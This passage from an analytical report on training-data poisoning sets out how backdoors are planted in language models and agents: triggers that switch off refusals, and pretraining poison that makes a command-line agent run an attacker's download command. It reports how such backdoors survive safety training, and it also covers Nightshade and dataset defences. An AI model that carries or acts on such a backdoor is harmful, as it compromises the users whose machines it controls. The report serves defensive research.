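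The number of poisoned examples needed in one experiment therefore doesn't reliably predict the number needed in another. Even among text models, removing refusals can take far fewer examples than Pallakonda's team needed. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed refusals in more than 90% of tests with about 90 poisoned examples among 24,500.

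| Study | Data | Number that worked | Number that failed or weakened | Range of clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Terzis | Images with captions | 300 | 75, beyond a million pairs | 50,000 to 3 million pairs |
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Text only | 250 | 100 | 6 billion to 260 billion tokens |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Text only | About 1,000 | Fewer than 750 | 795 to 3,181 examples |
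| Sanderson and colleagues | Text only | About 90 | – | One size |
| Zhang and colleagues, all examples with the word relabelled | Images with text | 10, 116 and 1,532 | 5, 70 and 919, with honest examples left in | One size for each collection |

### Clean fine-tuning after an image backdoor

Developers nearly always train a model further after the stage an outsider is likely to poison. They hope this overwrites any backdoor, even one nobody knows is there.

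Tao and colleagues poisoned LLaVA-1.5 by pairing 92 images with jailbreak captions. To test whether clean data would remove the poison, they then trained the model on 10,000 clean examples from LLaVA's instruction data and repeated their attacks.

| Attack | Before clean training | After clean training |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play text, two turns | 83.5% | 20.3% |
| Role-play text, one turn | 20.3% | 18.9% |
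| Fiction text, two turns | 28.1% | 39.6% |
| Fiction text, one turn | 0.4% | 28.4% |

The paper's summary reports that the attack kept a "comparable" success rate in three of the four settings and concludes that it is hard to erase. But the success rate of the strongest attack fell by 63 percentage points, to about the 21.6% of the original, unpoisoned model. The one-turn role-play attack was already at that level before the clean training, so there was no poisoning effect to remove.

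The fiction text did become more effective. Tao and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning made the model more willing to hold a conversation and less likely to refuse. If so, the increase may have little to do with the poison. Tuning an unpoisoned model on the same 10,000 examples and asking it the same questions would help check this, but they do not appear to report such a test.

The extra training also appears to have undone much of the earlier fine-tuning, including the harmless part. In the role-play model, one measure of how closely captions matched the reference captions fell from 6.8 to 2.4, close to the original model's 1.9. The 10,000 examples were general instruction data, not designed to teach refusals, so the experiment doesn't show what dedicated safety training would have done.

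Clean data worked better against Zhang and colleagues' image-search attack on the photographs. They trained CLIP on the poisoned set for 20 passes and then on the clean version for five, which cut the attack's success rate from 100% to about 10%. The clean version contained the correct results for the examples they had relabelled, which is close to the best case for a developer.

They also built a stronger version of the backdoor by slightly altering the poisoned pictures during training, so that the model had to rely more on the trigger word. It still worked more than 60% of the time after the same clean training. Making these changes requires access to the training process, which someone who only contributes data does not have.

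### Safety training in text models

Sanderson and colleagues tested whether safety training removes a backdoor planted during earlier fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models of 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters so that a particular phrase switched off refusals. They then trained the models on clean preference data, using either DPO or PPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which a second model scores the answers. Both methods brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero at every model size.

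The team argues that the training deactivates the backdoor without eliminating it. They had poisoned about 22 of the refusal examples (0.5%) in the first stage. When they also poisoned up to 1% of the DPO preference data with the same trigger, the success rate rose to nearly 100%. Without the earlier poison, reaching that rate required poisoning 2% of the preference data.

The contrast was sharper with PPO, where poisoning only the first stage or only 5% of the preference data had little effect, but doing both restored the backdoor. The developer's clean safety training had worked, but it left the model easier to attack again. To exploit this, an attacker would have to poison two separate datasets, or two attackers would have to choose the same trigger by chance.

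A backdoor can also enter much earlier, through pretraining text. When Souly and colleagues kept training a model backdoored this way on clean text, the backdoor faded slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. They did not put any of their pretrained models through realistic safety training.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), a team from Berkeley, Illinois, Anthropic and other institutions, trained text-only models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. The models had 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. The poisoned text was meant to make them output a command that downloads an attacker's program and runs it on the user's machine.

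The team then turned each model into a command-line agent using only clean data. They fine-tuned it on about 144,000 examples, including 15,000 on safety, applied DPO with 9,369 pairs of better and worse answers to safety-related requests, and finished with reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the attack succeeded on 92.0% of prompts after fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning.

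The 92.7% does not mean that the agent ran the malicious command 92.7% of the time. The team gave the model each prompt 32 times and counted a success if the command appeared at least once. A measure like this can make a rare behaviour look common. If a command had a 5% chance of appearing in each answer, independently of the others, the chance of seeing it at least once in 32 answers would be:

1 − 0.95³² ≈ 0.81, or 81%

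The command appeared in 50.9% of individual answers. Hu and colleagues defend the 32-try measure by arguing that a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for an agent that runs all day, but the single-answer rate is better for comparison with other studies.

| Model and trigger | At least once in 32 answers | Share of single answers |
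|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters, ordinary file path | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion parameters, ordinary file path | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion parameters, ordinary file path | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| 4 billion parameters, rare string of characters | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The file-path trigger was any path containing a certain company's name, so the company's own staff could set it off by accident. Part of its lead over the rare string may come from the test prompts. The file-path prompts asked for help setting up software, and the paper's example requests a remote setup script, which is close to what the malicious command is disguised as. The team removed requests to download or install anything from the rare-string prompts. They do not appear to report how the poisoned models handled the same setup requests with a different company's path.

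The form of the poison mattered more than its amount. The successful documents stated the planted rule as a fact in ordinary prose, such as a note in a software changelog. When the team wrote the poison as sample conversations instead, the rate for the 4-billion-parameter model fell from 92.7% to 3.2%. The team suspects that clean chat training overwrites a learned response more easily than a learned belief.

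Safety training removed the backdoor in Sanderson's experiment but not in Hu's, although both teams took their safety preferences from the same public dataset. One likely reason is that Sanderson's backdoor affected refusals, which the preference data trains directly, while Hu's affected which commands to run on a server, which the data does not cover. This explanation is untested because the experiments also differ in the stage and amount of poisoning. It fits the results from image search, where the training that removed the backdoor included correct answers for the trigger word.

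Hu and colleagues needed about 500,000 poisoned documents for their main result. With 2,500, or 0.0005% of the data, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the command in at least one of 32 answers for 1.4% of prompts. That figure comes from a single training run with the weaker, rare-string trigger. A run with 20 times as many poisoned documents scored only 0.8%, so both rates are close to the noise.

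These numbers would be hard to reach through web comments. Graf and colleagues estimated a survival rate of 0.13%, so getting 500,000 documents into a dataset would take nearly 400 million attempts, and getting 2,500 in would take about 2 million. Buying expired domains has been a cheaper way to poison 0.1% of image datasets, but Hu's backdoor depends on the text, which a domain buyer cannot change.

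## Has image training data been poisoned outside the laboratory?

Artists openly post pictures that they have altered to disrupt image generators, and the tools they use have millions of downloads. Nobody appears to have shown that these pictures damaged a commercial model, or that secretly planted training images made a deployed model misbehave. Carlini and colleagues found no signs that anyone had poisoned two public datasets through expired domains, but their search could easily have missed an attack.

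### The search for malicious domains

An attacker can buy an expired domain and swap its pictures. To find signs of this, Carlini and colleagues searched for domains where both the owner and the pictures had changed. They compared current pictures with the originals and looked up each domain's last purchase date in public registration records.

The researchers started with CC-3M because they had its original image files. Among domains hosting more than ten images, only one had a new owner and images that looked different. It belonged to a domain squatter, whose server answered every image request with an advertisement. An exact comparison of the files, which detects even invisible changes, found two more domains. Their registrations had temporarily lapsed, but their owners had not changed and had only re-encoded the images.

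LAION-400M was harder to check because nobody had saved the original files. The team had only the original CLIP embeddings, so it counted a picture as changed if the cosine similarity between its old and new embeddings was below 0.99. By this measure, about 175 million pictures, or 43% of the dataset, had changed by April 2022. By August, 183 million had changed, spread over 4.2 million of the dataset's 5.6 million domains. The team checked a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changed pictures, and found none that looked malicious. Some still belonged to their original owners, and others were for sale or had redacted records.

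The number of changed images rose by only 8 million in four months, so many of the first 175 million changes may come from differences in how software resized or encoded the pictures. Whatever caused the changes, an attack would be hard to spot among them. Carlini and colleagues used 1,000 images to make a model mislabel one picture, which would be only one in every 183,000 changed images.

The size of the sample also limits what it can rule out. Suppose the team had checked 3,000 domains at random and found nothing. The usual 95% upper limit on the share of malicious domains would then be about 3 divided by the sample size:

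3 / 3,000 = 0.1%, or about 4,200 of the 4.2 million domains

An attacker with $60 could buy only a few domains. Checking the 700 domains with the most changes improves the chance of catching an attacker who bought large domains, but many of the 700 are probably busy sites that were never for sale.

The search would also have missed an attacker who broke into a website instead of buying it, or who altered pictures too slightly to lower the similarity score. It ended in August 2022, before the method became widely known, and no one appears to have repeated it since.

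### How Nightshade works

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion learn to match words with images from captioned pictures. Nightshade, a program from the University of Chicago, alters pictures so that a generator trained on them learns, for example, to draw a cat when a user asks for a dog.

The simplest way to poison image training data is to give pictures false captions, such as labelling cats as dogs. In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) found that 1,000 such pairs made generators draw the wrong thing more than 90% of the time. However, a filter that checks whether captions match their pictures caught 89% of the false pairs.

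Nightshade keeps the caption truthful and changes the picture instead. It takes a photo of a dog, x, and a generated picture of a cat, a, and looks for a small change, δ, that solves this problem:

minimise the distance between F(x + δ) and F(a), while keeping δ too small for people to notice

The attack alters a picture of a dog so that people still see a dog, but an image generator extracts features close to those of a cat. A generator trained on the altered picture and its true caption connects the word "dog" with cats. The caption filter caught only 47% of these pairs, because it extracts features differently from the generator. Removing the pairs it caught reduced the attack's success by less than 4%. A CLIP-style check like the one LAION used is therefore weak protection against an attacker who alters pictures and leaves the captions true.

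### What the Nightshade tests measured

Shan and colleagues trained one image generator from scratch on a million image-caption pairs and updated three existing ones with 100,000 new pairs each. With 50 Nightshade images in the training data, the generators drew the wrong thing about 70% to 80% of the time, and with 200, more than 84% of the time. Unpoisoned generators did so less than 8% of the time. Poisoning "dog" also disrupted the images generated for related words such as "puppy" and "husky" but had little effect on those for unrelated words.

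When the team poisoned 250 different words with 100 images each, one generator's pictures got worse for every prompt. That took 25,000 poisoned images, which would be a fifth of the training data if the update again contained 100,000 clean pairs.

The poison counts for single words are low because the generators had little clean data to learn from. The model trained from scratch had an average of 2,260 clean images related to each target concept. The number of poisoned images needed for a 90% success rate stayed at about 2% of the number of clean images as that number grew. The table applies this 2% to LAION-Aesthetic, a set of 600 million image-caption pairs that developers have often used to train generators.

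| Concept | Share of pairs related to it | Clean pairs | Poisoned images needed at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portrait | 3.28% | 19.7 million | about 394,000 |
| Dragon | 0.104% | 624,000 | about 12,500 |
| Anime | 0.036% | 216,000 | about 4,300 |
| Alien | 0.012% | 72,000 | about 1,400 |

Nobody has tested the 2% rule at this scale. For many backdoors, the number of poisoned images needed barely grew with the dataset, but there is good reason to expect it to grow here, because every correctly captioned picture of a dragon counteracts the poison.

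Updates to existing models are easier to poison. The three generators had already trained on an average of 986,000 clean pictures per concept, yet a few hundred altered images in the update were enough to poison them. After the team poisoned one generator with 500 images and then trained it on 200,000 more clean pairs, it still drew the wrong thing 84% of the time.

### How many people use these tools, and can developers undo them?

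People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days. By mid-2025, Nightshade and Glaze, an earlier tool from the same group, had almost nine million downloads together, according to the University of Cambridge. Most were probably of Glaze, which had almost seven million by itself, according to University of Chicago Magazine. Glaze hides an artist's style from someone who fine-tunes a generator on 10 to 20 of that artist's pictures. It works poorly for poisoning a generator's main training, where Shan and colleagues needed about 800 Glaze images to poison one concept. Download counts also don't measure how many altered pictures people posted or how many ended up in a training set.

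Developers can now remove much of the poison. Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, trained a neural network to reconstruct the pattern that a protection tool has added to a picture, so that their program can subtract it. The program recognised Nightshade images with 99.98% accuracy. If it missed only 0.02% of them on the open web, two or three of the 12,500 poisoned dragon images in the table would get through. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) attributes the result to the regularity of the added patterns, which are simpler than the pictures underneath.

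LightShed also weakens one of the arguments for Nightshade, because a developer who can clean an altered picture has no need to leave it out of the training data. Shan and colleagues had reasoned that a good detector would still help artists, since developers would exclude the altered pictures.

Timing puts artists at a disadvantage too. As *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) points out, an artist prepares a picture against one known model and can't control what happens to it after publication. Someone who wants to use the picture can choose the cleaning method and the model later. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) likewise warns that an artist has only one chance to protect a picture. Earlier work had found that adding noise to a picture or enlarging it weakens Glaze. A newer tool, introduced in *BlurGuard* (2025), withstood all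 seven cleaning methods its developers tried, but it protects pictures from AI editing, not from use in training.

### Poisoning private photos to protect them

*DP²-VL* (Miao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) proposes poisoning as a defence for people who share personal photos. An attacker could collect a person's photos from social media, add captions with names and relationships, and fine-tune a vision-language model on them. Anyone who showed the model another photo of that person could then learn their name, what they own or who their partner is. The team built a test set of about 1,800 images and found that models such as LLaVA and Qwen-VL could learn these connections.

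Their defence makes small changes to each photo before its owner posts it. The changes push the photo's features, as produced by the vision-language model's connecting layer, away from the original list of features, z, and towards its opposite, −z. A model fine-tuned on the altered photos learns to link the person's name to features that ordinary photos of them don't have, so it should fail to recognise the person in ordinary photos. The team also blurs, crops and adds noise to the pictures while computing the changes, so that the protection survives ordinary editing.

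The photo owner has an easier task than an artist using Nightshade, because the owner only has to disrupt a small adaptation of a model that relies on their own photos. Altered pictures can therefore make up much of the training data. But photos already online remain unprotected, and an attacker could try to remove the alterations before training.

### The argument over protest poisoning

Shan and colleagues defend poisoning as a way to make AI companies respect artists' wishes. Opt-out lists and instructions to crawlers are voluntary, and artists can't reliably check whether a company followed them. If ignoring these requests risked damaging a model, companies would have more reason to pay for licences. Artists can also cite concrete losses. BNN Bloomberg's *Artists are quitting Instagram and Facebook* (2026) describes a British watercolour painter, Matty Burnham, who found AI versions of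 his work for sale through fake profiles.

In an article that Stuff (2026) republished from The Conversation, three academics at Monash University argue that poisoning can be justified civil disobedience when the law permits serious injustice, even though it may break computer misuse laws in the United States or Britain. They also acknowledge a major problem, which is that people trust AI too much and may act on a poisoned model's mistakes.

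Critics mainly object that deliberate poisoning could harm systems it was not aimed at. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* (August 2026) argues that large AI companies filter their data, so poison is more likely to harm specialised systems in hospitals, banks or government, which often have fewer checks. Wilkowski's *AI poisoning* (Poland, 2026) accepts that people can manipulate models this way but doubts that doing so amounts to resistance against the exploitation of creative work.

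The objection is stronger for false text than for Nightshade, because a reader may believe a false medical claim, while a user who asks for a dog and gets a cat will notice. Nightshade images are also unlikely to disrupt CLIP-based safety filters, since Shan and colleagues found that Nightshade's changes to images had little effect on models that match pictures to captions.

Much of the wider "poison AI" movement targets data other than images. Poison Fountain, launched in January 2026, gives website owners links to faulty code that they can hide in their pages for AI crawlers to collect. Futurism reports that its organisers want to damage AI systems because they consider machine intelligence a threat to humanity. Someone with the same aim could use Nightshade's published method to poison images, even if they had no interest in protecting particular artwork.

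### Reported incidents

The public cases closest to a confirmed image-poisoning incident involve text. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a journalist who published an invented ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. Within 24 hours, leading chatbots were repeating it. Although the title refers to training data, the speed suggests that the chatbots found the page through web search, since developers don't normally retrain a model overnight.

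Novak (2026), in *Israel Seeds Internet With Articles From Opaque Group to Influence AI Chatbots*, reports that Israel has paid for online articles meant for chatbots to pick up. This shows that organisations with large budgets want to influence the output of AI models, but not that any of them have planted images.

There are also no good figures on how common data poisoning is. The security company Vectra AI found no estimate in any of the surveys or analyst reports it checked for *Data poisoning*. It cites malware that researchers found in May 2026 in the top trending model repository on Hugging Face, a public hub for AI models. That was a real attack on the AI supply chain, but malware in a repository is different from poisoned training images.

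### What the lack of incidents can tell us

The lack of reports is evidence against an attack only to the extent that an attack would have come to light. If p is the probability one would otherwise give to an attack having happened, and d is the chance that it would have led to a public report by now, then:

P(attack, given no report) = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose p, the probability of an attack before considering the lack of public reports, is 20% (an invented figure). If 90% of such attacks would have become public, the lack of reports lowers the probability to about 2%. If only 5% would have become public, the probability falls only to about 19%.

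The first case is closer to an attack that affects everyone, such as one that makes a popular generator draw cats when users ask for dogs. The second is closer to a backdoor, which does nothing until someone uses the trigger. Even then, the result may look like an ordinary mistake, such as the false alarms that Stable Diffusion's safety filter raised without any known attack.

Investigators who suspected poisoning could also struggle to prove it. *Artists Want to Prove Their Work Was Stolen by AI* (Wright, 2026) describes MIT research that found no way to establish a direct causal link between a generated image and a particular picture in the training data. The study did not involve poison, and many images planted to produce the same effect might be easier to trace than one artist's picture.

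The more often a backdoor is used, the more likely someone is to notice it. Years without a report are therefore stronger evidence against a widely shared backdoor than against one that an attacker is keeping in reserve. Another reason to keep p low, independent of the lack of reports, is that attackers often have easier options, such as the ordinary prompt that often got past Stable Diffusion's filter.

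## What do hashes and provenance records protect against?

Hashes protect against changes made to a picture after someone records its hash, but not against poisoning that happened earlier. Provenance records can also show who made a file and how they edited it, but a poisoned picture can have an accurate record. Few pictures have these records. In November 2026, only about one in 185 images on news sites carried the best-known kind. Hashes are easier to get, but the most popular program for downloading image datasets still doesn't check them by default.

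### How a hash check works

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Carlini and colleagues recommend SHA-256, whose fingerprints are 256 bits long. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different one. For a URL-indexed dataset, the check has three steps:

1. When collecting picture x, the maintainer computes h = SHA-256(x) and publishes h next to the picture's address and caption.
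2. Months or years later, a user downloads whatever the address now serves, x′, and computes SHA-256(x′).
3. If the result equals h, the user keeps the picture. Otherwise the download program discards it.

The buyer of an expired domain could get past this check only with a poisoned image that has the same hash as the original. Finding one by guesswork would take about 2²⁵⁶ (10⁷⁷) attempts, and no known shortcut makes it practical. The check therefore stops split-view poisoning. An attacker who had spent $60 on the domains behind 40,800 LAION-400M images could only cause those images to be dropped from the dataset.

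Protection starts when someone computes the hash, which may be well after the maintainer collected the picture. The table shows what happens to a poisoned picture in each case.

| When the attacker poisoned the picture | Hash made at collection | Hash made from a later download |
|---|---|---|
| Before collection | Passes | Passes |
| Between collection and the later download | Discarded | Passes |
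| After the later download | Discarded | Discarded |

LAION-400M's maintainers now publish SHA-256 hashes of its images, but Carlini and colleagues report that nobody saved the original image files. The hashes therefore presumably come from a later download, and any image replaced before that download would still match its hash.

A maintainer can also hash the wrong data. LAION-5B was first released with hashes of each image's URL and caption, which would still match after an attacker had replaced the image.

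### What the check costs

Websites often re-encode, crop or resize their pictures, or replace them with sharper versions. Any of these changes the hash. Carlini and colleagues measured the effect on CC-3M, because they had a copy of the original files from 2018. When they downloaded the dataset again in 2023, 2.9 million of its 3.3 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. The check would have discarded the other 1.8 million:

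1.8 million / 2.9 million ≈ 62% of the images still available

That leaves a third of the original dataset. Almost all of the discarded images were probably harmless, since the team's search of CC-3M for malicious domains found none. Even if an attacker had spent $1,000 on expired domains and poisoned all of the roughly 2,600 images on them, the check would have discarded nearly 700 harmless images for each poisoned one.

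The loss should be smaller for a newer dataset. If CC-3M lost usable images at a steady rate over the five years, counting both dead links and changed files, it lost about a fifth of its remaining usable images each year. Nobody appears to have measured whether the rate was steady. If it was, a dataset whose hashes are checked loses the smallest share of its images in the first year or so, and old datasets, which also have the most expired domains, lose the largest.

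### Perceptual hashes keep more images but are easier to fool

A perceptual hash is meant to stay the same when a picture is only resized or re-encoded. A typical algorithm shrinks the picture to a tiny greyscale version and records its rough pattern of light and dark. Two pictures count as the same if their hashes differ in only a few places. The COYO-700M dataset includes hashes of this kind, and online platforms use similar ones to recognise known illegal images.

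Such a check would probably have saved many of the 1.8 million changed images in CC-3M. It would also catch careless swaps, such as the domain squatter's advertisements in that dataset.

Perceptual hashing is much weaker against an attacker who knows about the check. Many different pictures share the same rough pattern, so an attacker can adjust a poisoned picture until its perceptual hash matches the original's. Carlini and colleagues cite several studies that defeated perceptual hashes this way, and conclude that switching to these hashes "would not meaningfully prevent" their attack.

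An attacker who buys an expired domain could put the original picture back online with barely visible changes like Nightshade's. A perceptual hash would probably accept the altered picture because it is designed to ignore small changes, but a cryptographic hash would reject it.

### Who checks hashes now

Before Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, only two of the ten datasets in their main study had cryptographic hashes of the images. These were PubFig and FaceScrub, small collections of celebrity faces with no official download program. The team looked at the six most popular unofficial programs for each dataset and found only one per dataset that checked the hashes. The one for PubFig did so only if the user ran a separate script.

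Six larger datasets have since added SHA-256 hashes: CC-3M, its successor Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The team also added a hash check to img2dataset, the most popular download program.

MMC4, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC all came out in 2023, after the first version of the paper, but had no image hashes. Nobody appears to have surveyed the datasets released since then, so it is unclear whether hashes have become normal practice.

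The PyPI page for *img2dataset*, on the main public index of Python software, describes the version available in October 2026. By default, the program computes and saves a SHA-256 hash of every image it receives, but does not compare the hash with anything. To reject changed images, users must turn on a separate option and name the dataset column that holds the published hashes. The instructions recommend this to anyone who wants to be "extra safe" and warn that some rejected images are still good.

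A developer who skipped the check can still compare the saved hashes with the published ones later and remove mismatches before training. The program normally shrinks each picture to 256 by 256 pixels and saves it as a new JPEG, so the stored file no longer matches the published hash. But the program computes the saved hash from the file as it arrived, before making these changes.

The example in the instructions uses MD5, an older hash function, instead of SHA-256. People can deliberately create two different files with the same MD5 hash. Someone who only buys an expired domain can't exploit this, because they did not make the original picture. But an attacker who made a harmless picture and a poisoned one with the same hash could plant the harmless one before collection and swap in the poisoned one later.

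### Making snapshots harder to time

Hashes don't stop frontrunning, in which an attacker edits a page just before a scheduled snapshot. The curator copies the page with the bad edit already in it, so the hash matches the altered copy. Defences against frontrunning are meant to make the attacker keep the edit online for longer, which gives volunteers more time to undo it.

One way is to copy the articles in random order, so that nobody can predict when the snapshot will reach a particular one. Carlini and colleagues put the average time volunteers take to undo vandalism on the English Wikipedia at 2.5 hours. If the copying is spread evenly over 24 hours, the chance that it reaches an article during those 2.5 hours is:

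2.5 / 24 ≈ 10%

Random order would cut the attack's success rate from about a third to a tenth, assuming that the attacker does not keep restoring the edit from new accounts. The starting figure is the 32% of reversions that take more than an hour, since attackers can time an edit to within about an hour. This is a fairer comparison than the team's main estimate of 6.5% for the English Wikipedia, which is a deliberate underestimate and makes random order appear worse than having no defence.

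The other defence is to hold the snapshot back while corrections come in. Only corrections from trusted moderators should count, because otherwise an attacker could use the waiting period to delete good material or add more poisoned data.

Both defences depend on somebody noticing the bad edit, so they work less well on articles that few people watch and in languages with few moderators. They would also do little against a picture whose changes are too small for a person to see. The team does not report that Wikipedia adopted either defence.

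### Signed records of how a picture was made

The best-known provenance standard for pictures comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. A camera, editing program or image generator attaches a manifest, also called content credentials, to each file. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the manifest as a set of signed statements about where the file came from, how people edited it and whether AI was involved. Signing requires a secret key, but anyone can check the signature with the matching public certificate. In October 2023, Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera to sign its photos.

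If the system works as intended, a valid manifest proves that the holder of a certain key signed the file and that nobody has altered the protected parts since. It does not prove that the picture is harmless, because a camera will sign a photo of any scene, including one with an object that an attacker has chosen as a trigger. The manifest also does not protect a caption taken from alt-text, which is stored in the web page rather than the image file. An attacker could therefore attach a false caption to a genuine, correctly signed photo.

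In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) analysed versions 2.2 to 2.4 of the standard and concluded that it does not meet its own security goals. They are from the company Hacker Factor, the US National Security Agency and the University of Maryland, Baltimore County.

In one example, Adam Horshack used a Nikon Z6 III to sign an AI-generated image as if the camera had taken it. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, an Adobe tool still reported the signature as valid and another tool reported it as invalid, but neither mentioned that Nikon had revoked the certificate. The standard makes checking for revocation optional to protect users' privacy.

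Golaszewski and colleagues also changed the GPS location in a photo from Google's Pixel 10 Pro, and a validator displayed the false location without a warning. The phone had stored the location in a part of the file that the manifest did not protect, which the standard allows so that people can remove private details later. In another test, the team replaced the timestamp that is supposed to show when someone signed a picture, so a developer who wanted only pictures signed before a certain date could not rely on it.

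Signatures can also stop validating over time. A picture from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed. A developer building a long-lived dataset would therefore need to check each manifest when the file arrives and save the result. Some of these problems may be temporary, since the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the standard adopted some of the team's suggestions, but version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of their concerns.

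For web-scale training, the more immediate problem is that hardly any pictures have a manifest. The IPTC, the news industry's standards body, checks images from major news publishers every month. Its *Metawatch* (2026) reports that about 40 of 7,350 images from 477 sites (0.54%) had a manifest on 1 November 2026. At that rate, a new crawl of 400 million pictures would contain about 2.2 million with a manifest, and some of those would fail validation.

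The share rose from 0.09% in May to 0.22% in July, according to IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026), though part of the increase may come from the IPTC adding publishers to its sample. These figures cover only news sites, and no similar count appears to exist for the web as a whole.

According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove a picture's manifest. A missing manifest is therefore no reason for suspicion. The download program img2dataset can also remove manifests, because it re-encodes pictures by default. The details it saves include a file's camera data but not its content credentials, so a developer who wanted to check the credentials would have to do so before the pictures are re-encoded.

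### Signed releases, ingredient lists and stored copies

A maintainer can sign a whole dataset as well as the pictures in it. The signature proves that a user has the release the maintainer published. For a URL-indexed dataset, the signature covers the addresses and captions, but it covers the pictures only if the index also contains their hashes. If it does, a user can check the signature on the index and then use the hashes to check each picture.

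These protections still depend on the maintainer. Someone who uploads a poisoned fine-tuning dataset can sign it, and the signature will correctly show that it came from them. An intruder who takes over an honest maintainer's account could give some users a different list from everyone else. Carlini and colleagues suggest exposing such a switch with a public log of addresses, captions and hashes, similar to the logs that record certificates for secure websites.

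In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the G7 countries published a standard list of details for AI products, called a software bill of materials for AI. The Italian and German agencies negotiated it, according to ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from France's cybersecurity agency. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) reports that the list includes cryptographic hashes, a model's history and the provenance of its datasets.

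If someone discovered poison in a public dataset, such lists could help companies find out which of their models were trained on it. The lists do not show that a dataset is clean, and they help only if developers fill them in accurately. The agencies also call the elements "not mandatory", as quoted by SecurityWeek.

Developers can also keep their own copy of the pictures and log every change to it. The copy prevents split-view poisoning after the download, and developers can use the log to trace a bad picture to its source and check whether an employee or intruder altered it later. The copy will still contain any pictures that were poisoned before the download.

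Copies of large datasets take a lot of space. In a test described on PyPI, downloading LAION-5B took ten machines seven days and produced 240 terabytes of data. A permanent record can also conflict with the need to delete pictures. LAION, for example, had to remove links to suspected child abuse material. A developer could keep a permanent log of hashes and delete the pictures.

### What cybersecurity agencies recommend

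The most detailed official advice is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the NSA wrote with two other US agencies and its counterparts in Britain, Australia and New Zealand. It adopts most of the defences Carlini's team proposed, including hash checks and randomised or delayed snapshots.

The guidance also asks curators to download their own datasets again from time to time and to remove any altered item or mark it for review. In principle, review could reduce the waste from hash checks, because a curator could approve a picture that a website had only resized. For CC-3M, that would have meant reviewing 1.8 million changed pictures over five years.

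For stored data, the agencies recommend a signed database that keeps every earlier version. If a developer permanently crops or resizes a picture, the result is saved as a new entry with a note of what changed. The training program should verify the database's certificate before each run and stop if the check fails. The guidance also recommends content credentials, but acknowledges that they can't show whether a picture is "true". The guidance came out eleven months before Golaszewski's team, which included an NSA researcher, warned against relying on C2PA for high-stakes uses.

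Web crawls are harder to protect because there is no trusted original to hash. The agencies suggest accepting an image-caption pair only if it appears on many different websites. An attacker would then have to control many sites, but the rule would also exclude the many legitimate images that appear on only one site. Carlini and colleagues, who proposed the idea, left the details to future work. The agencies advise organisations that can't vet web-crawled data properly not to use it until there are better ways to establish trust.

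The guidance's suggestion to add clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned examples, if there are few of them, now looks weak. Five months after the guidance came out, Souly and colleagues found that extra clean text did little to weaken a backdoor.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) first published a newer guide in October 2025 and updated it in March 2026. The guide's chapter on data does not repeat that suggestion. Agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States co-signed the guide. NCSC-NZ published New Zealand's edition as *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*.

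The guide states that earlier joint reporting on AI data security "confirmed" that attackers are already poisoning training data. But the 2025 guidance it links to calls these attacks "viable threats" and describes no actual incident in its discussion of poisoning, so the statement is weak evidence that such attacks have happened.

NCSC-NZ warns that hashes and signatures only check that data matches what its source published, so they miss any changes made before publication. It therefore advises organisations to keep outside data on isolated systems and scan it for poisoning before using it, even if every hash matches.

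## Can poisoned pairs be detected before, during or after training?

Developers can detect many poisoned pairs, but no method catches every kind of attack, and nobody appears to have tested one on a dataset as large as LAION-400M. The most promising approach is to look for images that a trained model places far from most others. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, removed the most unusual 10% of 2.3 million image-caption pairs, and a patch backdoor that had worked every time stopped working. Other methods change how the model trains, scan the finished model, or clean the images that users submit. Attackers have got past several of these methods when they knew which one the developer was using.

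### What a filter costs when poison is rare

Suppose that 300 of 3 million pairs are poisoned, the rate at which Carlini and Terzis's backdoor worked about half the time. A filter catches 90% of the poisoned pairs and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones:

poisoned pairs caught = 0.9 × 300 = 270

poisoned pairs left = 300 − 270 = 30

clean pairs flagged = 0.01 × 2,999,700 ≈ 30,000

share of flags that are correct = 270 / (270 + 30,000) ≈ 0.9%

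A reviewer would have to check about 112 flagged pairs to find each poisoned one, so a flag is poor evidence of an attack. But deleting every flagged pair without review removes only 1% of the dataset, a small loss for web data, which developers already filter heavily.

The 30 remaining pairs would probably be too few for a patch backdoor, since even 75 pairs had only about half the effect of 300 in Carlini and Terzis's tests. An attack on one chosen picture is harder to stop because it can work with as few as three pairs.

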